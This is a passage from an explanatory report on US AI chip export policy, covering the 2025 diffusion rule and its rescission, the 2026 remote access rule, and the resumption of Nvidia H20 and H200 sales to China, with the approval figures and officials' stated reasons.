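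BIS measured these shares in TPP, so an older chip used up less of the allowance. Seven percent of this company's total is about 111 million TPP, enough for 7,000 H100s or about 22,000 A100s, the previous generation, at 4,992 TPP each. The limits also grew with a company's total, so one with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in India.

The company could use the 7,000 chips in India to run models for customers there without further restriction. It could also use them to fine-tune an existing frontier model, if fine-tuning took no more than a quarter of the computation used in the original training. But it needed BIS's permission to train a closed model there with 10^26 operations or more. It probably wouldn't have tried with only 7,000 H100s, because the run would have taken over 13 months.

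### Control of model weights

To keep others from copying finished models, BIS also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and would normally have refused one for recipients based outside the allied group. The control covered weights that foreign companies produced with American-controlled chips. It would have applied almost immediately to Grok 3, released in February 2025, which took roughly 3 × 10^26 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate.

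Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold, and it judged that for the time being the benefits of open models, including to independent safety research, outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. That exemption was sensible, but it would have let foreign developers decide how long the control lasted. If a Chinese company had released an open model as good as an American closed one, the American model would no longer have needed a licence. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between open and closed models in 2026, and at that pace a new frontier model would have stayed under control for only about that long.

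Companies based in the United States or an allied country could store controlled weights in most of the world without a licence, provided the data centre met security conditions. BIS would have required:

- an outside audit every year against the standards for the US government's own sensitive cloud systems;
- storage on machines that no other organisation used;
- vetting of everyone with access, and a programme for detecting insiders who might steal the weights;
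- limits on how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights.

Under the last condition, if someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed service through it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which can be copied in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second. Almost any ordinary connection would have been fast enough for the condition to apply.

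Operators had until January 2026 to meet these conditions. The control on model weights applied only when weights went abroad or moved within a foreign country, so a laboratory that kept its weights in California needed no licence. The rule would therefore have done little about the poor security at the laboratories themselves, which worried Aschenbrenner.

### The government's reasons

BIS gave much the same reasons as in its earlier rules, with more emphasis on misuse. It cited American intelligence and homeland security assessments that AI could support advanced military systems and cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and enable mass surveillance. Its example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives an amateur instructions and helps with troubleshooting. BIS also worried that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in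 countries without controls.

In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), Sullivan said the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". Concentrating training there would have made frontier developers easier to regulate, because fewer governments would have had to agree. Sullivan presented the rule as a way to preserve and extend American leadership.

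The preamble to the rule never mentions AI systems escaping human control, though it comes close in two places. In one, BIS quotes Biden's National Security Memorandum, which warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections. That could describe a misaligned system or an ordinary accident.

In the other, BIS lists the benefits of spreading advanced AI in stages. One is a fuller understanding of each generation's risks and "the development of safety mitigations" before the best weights and largest clusters spread around the world. The rule thus argued that delaying others would leave time that could be used for safety work. The introductions to the chip rules of 2022 to 2024 contain no similar argument.

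This still differs from Amodei's lead-time argument, in which the leader slows down before building something dangerous. BIS wanted American developers to keep going at full speed while everyone else stayed about a generation behind. It hoped to gain time after a model existed, while only companies in the United States and allied countries had it. That time helps against misuse, because developers can improve their safeguards and hospitals or software companies can prepare before a capability spreads. It does little about a model that is already misaligned when its American developer first runs it.

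BIS also gave this reason in only one sentence of a preamble about 13 pages long, and did not require anyone to do the safety work. The sentence is evidence that someone in the government had thought about time and safety together, but weak evidence that this shaped the rule, because most of the limits would look the same if BIS had cared only about theft, diversion and American leadership.

### Objections and answers

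BIS issued the rule a week before Biden left office and took public comments only after issuing it. Companies would have to comply from 15 May 2025, under President Trump, who had promised to cut regulation.

#### The chip and cloud companies

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, said the government had drafted it in secret and that it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, had already claimed that the rule would shrink the world market for American AI chips by 80 percent and hand that market to China.

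Glueck's figure is close to the share of the world's countries that were in the middle group. It can't refer to sales, because most AI compute ends up in the United States, and the rule didn't limit how much American buyers could purchase.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a more careful objection in February 2025. He thought customers in places like Switzerland or India would hesitate to build on American technology if they couldn't be sure of getting more chips later, and would turn to Chinese suppliers. He asked the new administration to drop the numerical limits but keep the security requirements. His proposal would have kept several of the parts that mattered most for safety, and Microsoft was one of the companies that would have had to pay for them.

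Huawei could not have taken over many of these customers soon, because its output is tiny compared with Nvidia's and buyers in China want nearly all of it. The argument is stronger over the longer term. BIS set limits only up to 2027, so a government planning a data centre for 2030 could not know whether it would be able to buy enough chips to fill it, and had good reason to help an alternative supplier get started.

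#### Allied governments

The rule exempted ten of the European Union's 27 member states. A company in Berlin could buy chips freely, while one in Warsaw needed a licence, although both countries are in the EU single market and NATO. The European Commission protested on the day of the announcement, and the Polish government also objected.

BIS had put countries in the allied group if their governments had taken steps to keep advanced technology from being diverted and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common interests. A few exclusions were hard to explain by these criteria. But BIS could have moved countries between groups and kept the rest of the rule, so the complaint is a better argument for amending it than for dropping it.

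#### The defence

Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2024 paper on governing compute, analysed the rule for RAND in January 2025. He thought it would let the United States use its dominance in AI chips to spread security standards to data centres abroad, although much would depend on how BIS carried it out. An operator in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that wanted a large cluster had nowhere else to buy one, so it would probably have accepted audits and inspections.

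Anthropic supported the rule in a position paper on 30 April 2025, mainly because it would protect the American advantage in compute. It proposed letting countries with good security buy more chips through agreements with Washington, giving BIS more money for enforcement, and lowering the limit for small orders that need no licence. Under that limit a buyer could get 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $40 million, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would set up many small buyers.

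The paper mentioned smugglers hiding chips in artificial baby bumps and in shipments of live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". The exchange got a lot of attention but barely addressed the underlying disagreement, which was whether selling more chips abroad or keeping them scarce would help the American position more.

### May 2025: the rule is dropped

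On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. BIS gave three reasons: the rule would have stifled American innovation, imposed burdensome requirements on companies, and undermined relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia, Oracle and the excluded governments had raised the same objections. BIS did not say whether the rule would have reduced the risks described in the rule's preamble.

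The diplomatic reason had practical importance that week because Trump was visiting the Gulf. He was in Saudi Arabia on the day his administration announced it was dropping the rule, and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a company owned by the Saudi state. Two days later he was in the United Arab Emirates, which according to Reuters had a preliminary deal to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The rule would have allowed large data centres in the Gulf, but only with security audits, an arrangement between the governments and limits on training. Importing 500,000 chips a year would have been very hard to fit under its ceilings.

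BIS published guidance with the announcement, warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips might violate American export rules and listing signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China. It also warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to let Chinese customers train AI models if they knew the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Cloud companies without that knowledge could keep renting computing power to Chinese customers. BIS had told the industry years earlier that providing computing power was a service that export rules did not cover.

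#### What was lost

The US dropped the diffusion rule before anyone had to comply with it, so its protections were never applied in practice. According to National Law Review, BIS formally removed them in November 2026.

| Part of the diffusion rule | What it could have done for safety | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and security conditions for closed weights | Make frontier models harder to steal | Nothing comparable |
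| Frontier training by approved operators only in the US and allied countries | Keep frontier developers under a few governments | Nothing comparable |
| Limits about a year behind the frontier | Give time for safety measures before capabilities spread | Nothing comparable |
| Half-yearly reports of chips, by data centre | Start a partial register of the world's AI chips | Monthly reports on some sales to five countries |

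The loss of the chip reports may matter more than it seems. Every approved operator would have told BIS twice a year how many advanced chips it had, where they were and which had failed or gone missing. Inspectors would need records like these to check any future limit on AI training, and the records are much harder to reconstruct later.

Dropping the export control on model weights matters more for misuse than for misalignment. Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, which BIS mentioned as a particular danger. But theft would also shorten any American lead.

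### Eighteen months without a replacement

After May 2025 the diffusion rule was still formally in force, but BIS did not apply it. Some of its provisions repeated older guidance or filled gaps in older rules, and companies could not tell which of these still applied, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. BIS later clarified that certain earlier chip controls remained in effect. The government drafted a replacement but withdrew it in March 2026.

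In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made it possible to sell the H200 chip to China on a case-by-case basis. Chinese companies also kept renting chips abroad.

#### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, showed how hard it was to distinguish legal renting from smuggling. Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it was helping Chinese companies get around the controls. The Singapore police were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no sign that chips had been diverted.

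At $15,000 per H100e, $2 billion buys roughly 130,000 H100e. Megaspeed would have broken the law by shipping such chips to China, but it could have kept them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers mostly within the law, and those customers could have trained much the same models. The report described only an investigation, so it isn't evidence that Megaspeed did anything illegal. But it does explain why officials who wanted to limit China's compute were unhappy with a rule that depended on the chips' location.

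By November 2026, chip diversion was getting attention worldwide, and Morrison Foerster says people in Washington expected the new Congress to examine the administration's record on it closely.

### The remote access rule

BIS announced the remote access rule on 15 November 2026. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Twelve million TPP is the combined computing power of about 750 H100s. BIS decides applications case by case.

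The total includes everything that such companies rent at one site, so ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. BIS also combines the totals of "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading one cluster over several buildings.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. American operators are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor would presumably need a licence.

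ByteDance might avoid that for part of its business. The rule exempts computing power used only to rank, filter or suggest content and products, as TikTok's feed does, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, so ByteDance could not use it for its chatbots.

#### Five more countries

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because it considers the risk of diversion there high. Buyers with an American parent company do not need a licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on what it sold and to whom. BIS can add countries to this list. Exports to the other countries that required licences before the diffusion rule, including China, require them again under the older rules.

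A local company in Jakarta therefore faces more paperwork than Microsoft would in the same city. Some governments complained about similar treatment under the diffusion rule, but this time the list of countries is much shorter and includes none in Europe.

#### How strict is the limit?

Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take four to six months to train a model as large as the leading Chinese open-weight models of 2025. A run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years. A Chinese company could keep each of many separate sites under the limit, but training needs chips that work together, and data centres that pool their chips for one training run would probably count as linked. Serving customers from many small sites is easier, but ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies now rent about a million H100e, and they would need over 1,300 unlinked data centres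 to keep that many without a licence.

The diffusion rule would have allowed most of this renting. It barred approved operators from using 10^26 or more operations to train a closed model for outsiders, but explicitly let them rent out chips for inference. Training the leading Chinese models of 2025 took less than 5 percent of that many operations. The Trump administration therefore ended up with a stricter rule on China's access to compute than the one it had dropped.

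If BIS refused every application and nobody evaded the rule, Chinese companies would lose about 37 percent of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, that loss would add about two months to the American lead. The actual effect will probably be smaller, because BIS may grant licences and an operator may not know who owns its customers. BIS tries to address the ownership problem by making exporters check, and if a data centre can't or won't say whether its customers belong to Chinese companies, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule also appears not to cover chips inside the United States, since renting those to a Chinese company doesn't involve exporting hardware.

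#### Is it legal?

BIS earlier advised that computing power is a service outside the export rules, which now makes it harder for BIS to restrict renting. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clear authority over renting, but Congress has not passed it. The new rule instead relies on BIS's existing authority over who may receive chips and for what purpose, and counts renting to Chinese companies as one of the restricted purposes. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports all of this, particularly where a foreign operator changes its customers and no chip moves.

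BIS also claims that some past renting was illegal. It says a licence was already required when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies that did this without a licence should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. A company that relied on the old advice now has to either report something it believed was legal or stay silent and hope that BIS is wrong.

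#### Who wanted it, and why

In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom disclaim their own rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. The most likely explanation is that the Commerce Department, which BIS belongs to, had resisted it. This supports the view in Beijing that the rule came out of a fight within the American government. It also raises doubts about enforcement, because the office that apparently did not want the rule will decide on licences.

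BIS says the rule ensures that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in other countries. In its announcement, BIS also speaks of keeping sensitive technology from being used against American national security and promoting American technology for legitimate business. It does not mention training advanced models, misuse by non-experts or time for safety measures. Morrison Foerster says the broader purpose of the chip controls is to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use to develop and deploy frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes.

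In the announcement, BIS calls the chips "super intelligence (SI) chips", following the administration's new name for AI. The term "superintelligence" comes from writing about machines that humans might be unable to control, but BIS uses it for a product it wants American companies to sell to most of the world.

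## Why did chip sales to China resume?

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, let them resume in July, and in December offered China the H200, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast. Officials said the sales would keep Chinese companies on American technology, keep Huawei from taking over the Chinese market, and earn money for the government. Some also said the H20 was part of a trade deal over rare earths, which explains the timing better than the other reasons. By May 2026 BIS had approved about 879,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but only a small share reached mainland China, largely because Beijing kept them out.

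### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 stayed just under the 2023 thresholds, so the government needed only a letter to stop its sale. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the chip in China, and five days later it said the requirement would apply indefinitely. Nvidia told investors that the government was worried about Chinese supercomputers. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a research group that claimed Tencent had put H20s into a data centre where it trained a large model, which probably broke an older rule on supercomputers.

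Nvidia could hardly sell the H20 anywhere else. For the quarter that ended on 27 April, the company reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for leftover stock and supplies it had already agreed to buy (NVIDIA, 2025).

In July the government assured Nvidia that it would grant licences after all, and gave AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, the same assurance for its MI308 chip. Becher describes intense lobbying beforehand by Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia. In August BIS approved both chips on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The service pointed to two possible legal problems: the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids BIS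 to charge for licences.

By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. It raised security concerns about the H20. In September its internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, and to cancel their orders. Huang said he was disappointed, but that Nvidia could serve a country only if the country wanted it to, according to Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s.

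Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip, but Trump decided against it in November. On 8 December he offered the H200 instead, writing on social media that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers in China" and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *Revealed*, 2026). The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had caught a smuggling network linked to China and seized more than $50 million worth of Nvidia technology (Rep. Amo's office, *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips*).

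### What each chip can do

The H20 is slow at training but good at running models, because the two tasks depend on different parts of a chip. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in total. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read all the weights about 57 times a second, and a single user gets at most 57 tokens a second. Each reading takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token, about two operations per weight, takes less than half a millisecond. The processor is therefore idle most of the time, and a faster one would hardly help.

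An H100 reads its memory more slowly, so it would generate about 48 tokens a second on the same model. This fits an early estimate in SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* that one of the chips Nvidia made for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models.

When a company serves many users together, the chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone's next token, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the reading stays the same. Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 users on the H20 and about 206 on the H200. In training, arithmetic is nearly always the limit because the chip processes a great many tokens at once.

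The table uses the H20's specifications from Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs* and Nvidia's usual figures for the H200. For training, it assumes both chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

| | H20 | H200 | Advantage of the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 times |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory speed | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 1.2 times |
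| Tokens per second, one user | 57 | 69 | 1.2 times |
| Tokens per second, all users together, at most | 2,100 | 14,100 | 6.7 times |
| Chips to train a model with 10^25 operations in 100 days | 19,500 | 2,900 | 6.7 times |

Chips run slower than this in practice, and long conversations also take up memory. With the example model loaded, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left for conversations and an H200 has 71. The H20 is nearly as good as the H200 for giving a few users quick answers, but far worse for training or for serving many users at once. Allowing the H20 mainly helped Chinese companies run models. The December decision offered them much more help with training, which matters more for how far they trail the leading American models.

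The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and Nvidia advertised its Blackwell successor as 30 times faster at inference. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) points out that Nvidia compared a 4-bit model on the new chip with an 8-bit model on the old one, chose a task that favours very large networks of chips, and ignored the difference in price. The think tank found that the two chips perform about equally per dollar on many inference tasks, though Blackwell is up to five times better on the tasks that suit it best. It also estimated that a Chinese company could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50 percent more money.

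IFP opposes large exports, but other evidence supports its comparison of the H200 with Chinese chips. The H200's specifications list about a third more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50 percent more memory speed. The gap is wider in actual use. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire (2025), *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Huawei plans to release nothing better than the H200 before the end of 2027. Each H200 also contains the kind of high-bandwidth memory that Huawei is short of and that BIS refuses to let China buy separately.

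### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned Trump's announcement into a rule on 15 January. BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is just under the TPP limit, which BIS probably set to include it. Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips exceed that limit.

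The seller has to show that:

- American customers won't wait longer for any of its advanced chips because of the sale, and that the sale won't take factory capacity away from them;
- its total exports of the product to China and Macau stay within 50 percent of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in TPP;
- the chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles;
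- the buyer checks its own customers, protects the site and names any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample of each shipment.

The laboratory checks that a chip is no faster than the seller claims, but its tests do not assess the safety of AI models.

BIS applies the more lenient policy only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a chip sent directly from there to China would still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring it to the United States first. The government can then charge a 25 percent import tariff. This avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which may be why the administration did not repeat the 15 percent arrangement. The route also reportedly gave the Chinese government a new worry, that chips might acquire hidden vulnerabilities while passing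 through American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

The volume cap is the only condition that directly limits how much compute China gets. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had sold around two million H200s in the United States, which would put the cap at about one million. The cap would rise slowly because American buyers are moving to newer chips. A chip made only for China would have a cap of zero because it would have no American sales, so Nvidia would gain nothing by designing one to fit just under the new limits, as it had done with earlier limits.

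One condition applies when a Chinese buyer rents out its chips. The seller must verify that neither the buyer nor its renters will share model weights trained on those chips with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company that trained a model on rented H200s from releasing its weights publicly, as most leading Chinese developers do. It is hard to see how Nvidia could verify such a promise, or what BIS could do about a model already on the internet.

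#### The reasons in the preamble

BIS gives its reasons in a few sentences. It cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and says the change is necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". It doesn't explain how selling China better chips would do that, and it doesn't mention Huawei, revenue or rare earths. The word "safety" appears once, in a general description of what testing laboratories do.

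BIS intends the conditions to keep China's advanced computing from overtaking America's in either capability or supply, whereas Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead. Read literally, the BIS standard would allow China to draw level, leaving the United States with no lead and so no time for caution. In practice the 50 percent cap is stricter than the stated aim, but it compares only H200s and leaves out the newer chips that American companies also own.

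### How many chips BIS approved, and how many arrived

Sellers, BIS, Beijing and journalists have all produced numbers for these sales, and the numbers measure different things.

| Date | Chips | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | about 400,000 | H200s that Beijing let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent import |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | Chips that Nvidia and AMD asked BIS to let them sell |
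| December 2025 to May 2026 | about 879,000 | Chips that BIS approved |
| Mid-May 2026 | none | Deliveries, according to Reuters' sources |
| Mid-July 2026 | "very few" | Shipments, according to the head of BIS |
| November 2026 | about 600,000 | H200s held in Hong Kong |
| November 2026 | about 10,000 each | H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had received |

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* attributes the approvals for more than 400,000 Nvidia H200 chips to the Chinese government, and adds that the buyers had not yet placed orders. It also reports that the US State Department was meanwhile holding up licences to push for tighter conditions. People sometimes quote the 400,000 as an American figure, and Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* mentions the approvals without saying which government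 gave them.

The best figures for American approvals come from licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists buyers including Tencent with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the car maker BYD with 4,000. These four account for about 31 percent of the 879,000 chips, and all of them are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it links to the Chinese military. McGuire called this "astonishing". Approving sales to companies on that list doesn't by itself prove that BIS broke its own rule, because BIS defines military users separately.

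The entries in the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records end in May, so they do not cover later deliveries.

#### The delay in Beijing

In March 2026 Huang said that Chinese customers had ordered H200 chips and that Nvidia was restarting production (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). Two months later, about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy the chips, but none had received any. A source told Reuters that the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia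 has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

The first sizeable deliveries seem to have come in August, when Beijing granted import licences to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. After the January rule, BIS still presumed denial for H200s that Chinese companies wanted for data centres in other countries. Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China, was one of the few places that could satisfy both governments. This may be why so many chips ended up there.

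On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200 and the H20, in the quarter to 25 October. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). If these were all H200s at an assumed price of $25,000 each, Nvidia sold just under 100,000. At that price the 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the reported number is too high.

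Kress gave no reason for stopping. Huang had resigned five days earlier, after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* quoted an analyst who thought the company wanted to reassure regulators. Nvidia also had little to lose. The sales made up about 2 percent of its revenue, and China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to a CSET researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

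How much the sales shorten the American lead depends heavily on how many of the approved chips are delivered. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, adding 100,000 H200s to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China would shorten the lead by less than a week. All 879,000 approved chips, which have about as much computing power as everything Huawei was expected to make in 2026, would shorten it by a little over a month. The 3.4 million the companies asked for would have shortened it by about three and a half months, close to half of the measured gap between American and Chinese models.

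#### Pressure on the licensing staff

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, from November 2026, cites three unnamed people in reporting that Kessler had pressed his staff in the preceding months to approve H200 sales faster. Earlier, in January, Nvidia's general counsel reportedly told officials drafting the H200 terms that he had met Trump, adding, "He wants this to go fast", according to Freedom Bunker.

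Nvidia says the reviews took more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. Both accounts could be true, since several departments have a say in licences and BIS may have hurried while others delayed. The approval of one buyer, New Matrix, suggests that the checks were not thorough. Reporters for *The New York Times* found its offices near Beijing empty, and Chinese company records connected its owners to an investment firm under American restrictions.

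### The officials' reasons

#### Keeping Chinese companies on American technology

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the administration had allowed H20 sales so that China would stay "addicted" to American technology. The idea is that AI developers write much of their software for Nvidia's chips and would have to rewrite and retest it to move to Huawei's. A steady supply of fairly good Nvidia chips gives them little reason to switch. Kessler defended the H200 rule on similar grounds in January 2026, saying the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (quoted in Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

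Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). The same article mentions a study that found numerical traces of Blackwell chips, which are illegal to sell to China, in the published weights of leading Chinese models.

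But very few of those chips came from the sales that Lutnick and Kessler were defending. Chinese companies had bought them earlier, rented them abroad or obtained them from smugglers. The companies remained dependent on Nvidia while legal sales were close to zero, so the sales were not needed to keep them dependent over a year or two, though they might be over ten years.

The plan also needed the Chinese government to cooperate, but Lutnick had announced the plan's purpose on television. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and turned against the H20 partly for that reason. Even without his remarks, Beijing had reason to hesitate before letting its industry rely on US chips, because Washington had shown in April that it could cut off the supply with a letter. Beijing considered making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips with every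 H200 order. Alibaba, one of the companies waiting for H200s, released its own AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E.

#### Keeping the market from Huawei

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued in July 2025 that selling the H20 would deny Huawei a huge share of the Chinese market, which it could use to grow and then compete worldwide. In November 2026, Trump said that if the United States doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ).

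For this to work, a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip has to buy fewer from Huawei. That is doubtful while Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. McGuire points out that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's output. Before the decision, IFP concluded that H200s would add to China's compute without replacing Chinese chips, and that Beijing's purchasing rules would create demand for Huawei's chips anyway.

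The events of 2026 support the second part of that forecast. Huawei's expected sales rose sharply while Washington was allowing sales of a better chip, Nvidia's H200, because Beijing restricted imports of it. Nvidia had once supplied about 95 percent of China's advanced chips, and the American approvals would have let it compete for much of that market again if Beijing had let the chips in. So few H200s arrived that it is still unknown whether they would have taken sales from Huawei.

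McGuire expected Beijing to give way. In December 2025 he called its refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get something better. Washington had by then offered something better, which fits his theory, but Beijing went on to hold back most of the H200s too. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, or it may have accepted a few years of chip shortages to build up its own industry. The longer the chips stay in Hong Kong, the more likely the second explanation seems, because every month without them hurts companies like Tencent.

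#### Money

Trump was the most open about revenue. In August 2025 he said he had asked Huang for 20 percent of the H20 sales and settled for 15, and in a December post he promised that the H200 policy would benefit taxpayers and support American jobs.

The sums have been small. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, less than an hour of federal spending. If Nvidia had delivered all 879,000 approved chips at $25,000 each, the government would have received about $5.5 billion. Revenue is a poor explanation for changing a national security policy, though it might make the decision easier to defend. Neither payment existed when the government reversed itself in July 2025.

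#### Rare earths and the trade talks

China mines and processes most of the world's rare earths, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences to export them and the magnets made from them. American car makers and weapons manufacturers need those magnets. In May the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted that restriction in July after China agreed to resume issuing licences for magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service.

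The government approved H20 sales in the same month. Lutnick told reporters that the approval had been part of the deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a negotiating chip that the government had used in talks with China. These admissions from two cabinet members carry some weight because officials usually deny trading security controls for commercial favours.

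BIS's later behaviour fits this explanation. By July 2026 it had not added a Chinese company to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held back listings for DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If the administration had wanted only to promote American chips, it could still have listed those companies.

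The case that the US traded chip sales for a Chinese concession is weaker for the H200. Trump approved its sale to China about six weeks after he and Xi agreed on the trade truce, and he said that Xi had responded positively, but neither government announced a Chinese concession. Huang had lobbied for months and may simply have persuaded Trump that the sale was good business. The administration was also divided. Lutnick favoured selling chips to China, while by late 2026 Bessent wanted a harder line.

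#### Older chips

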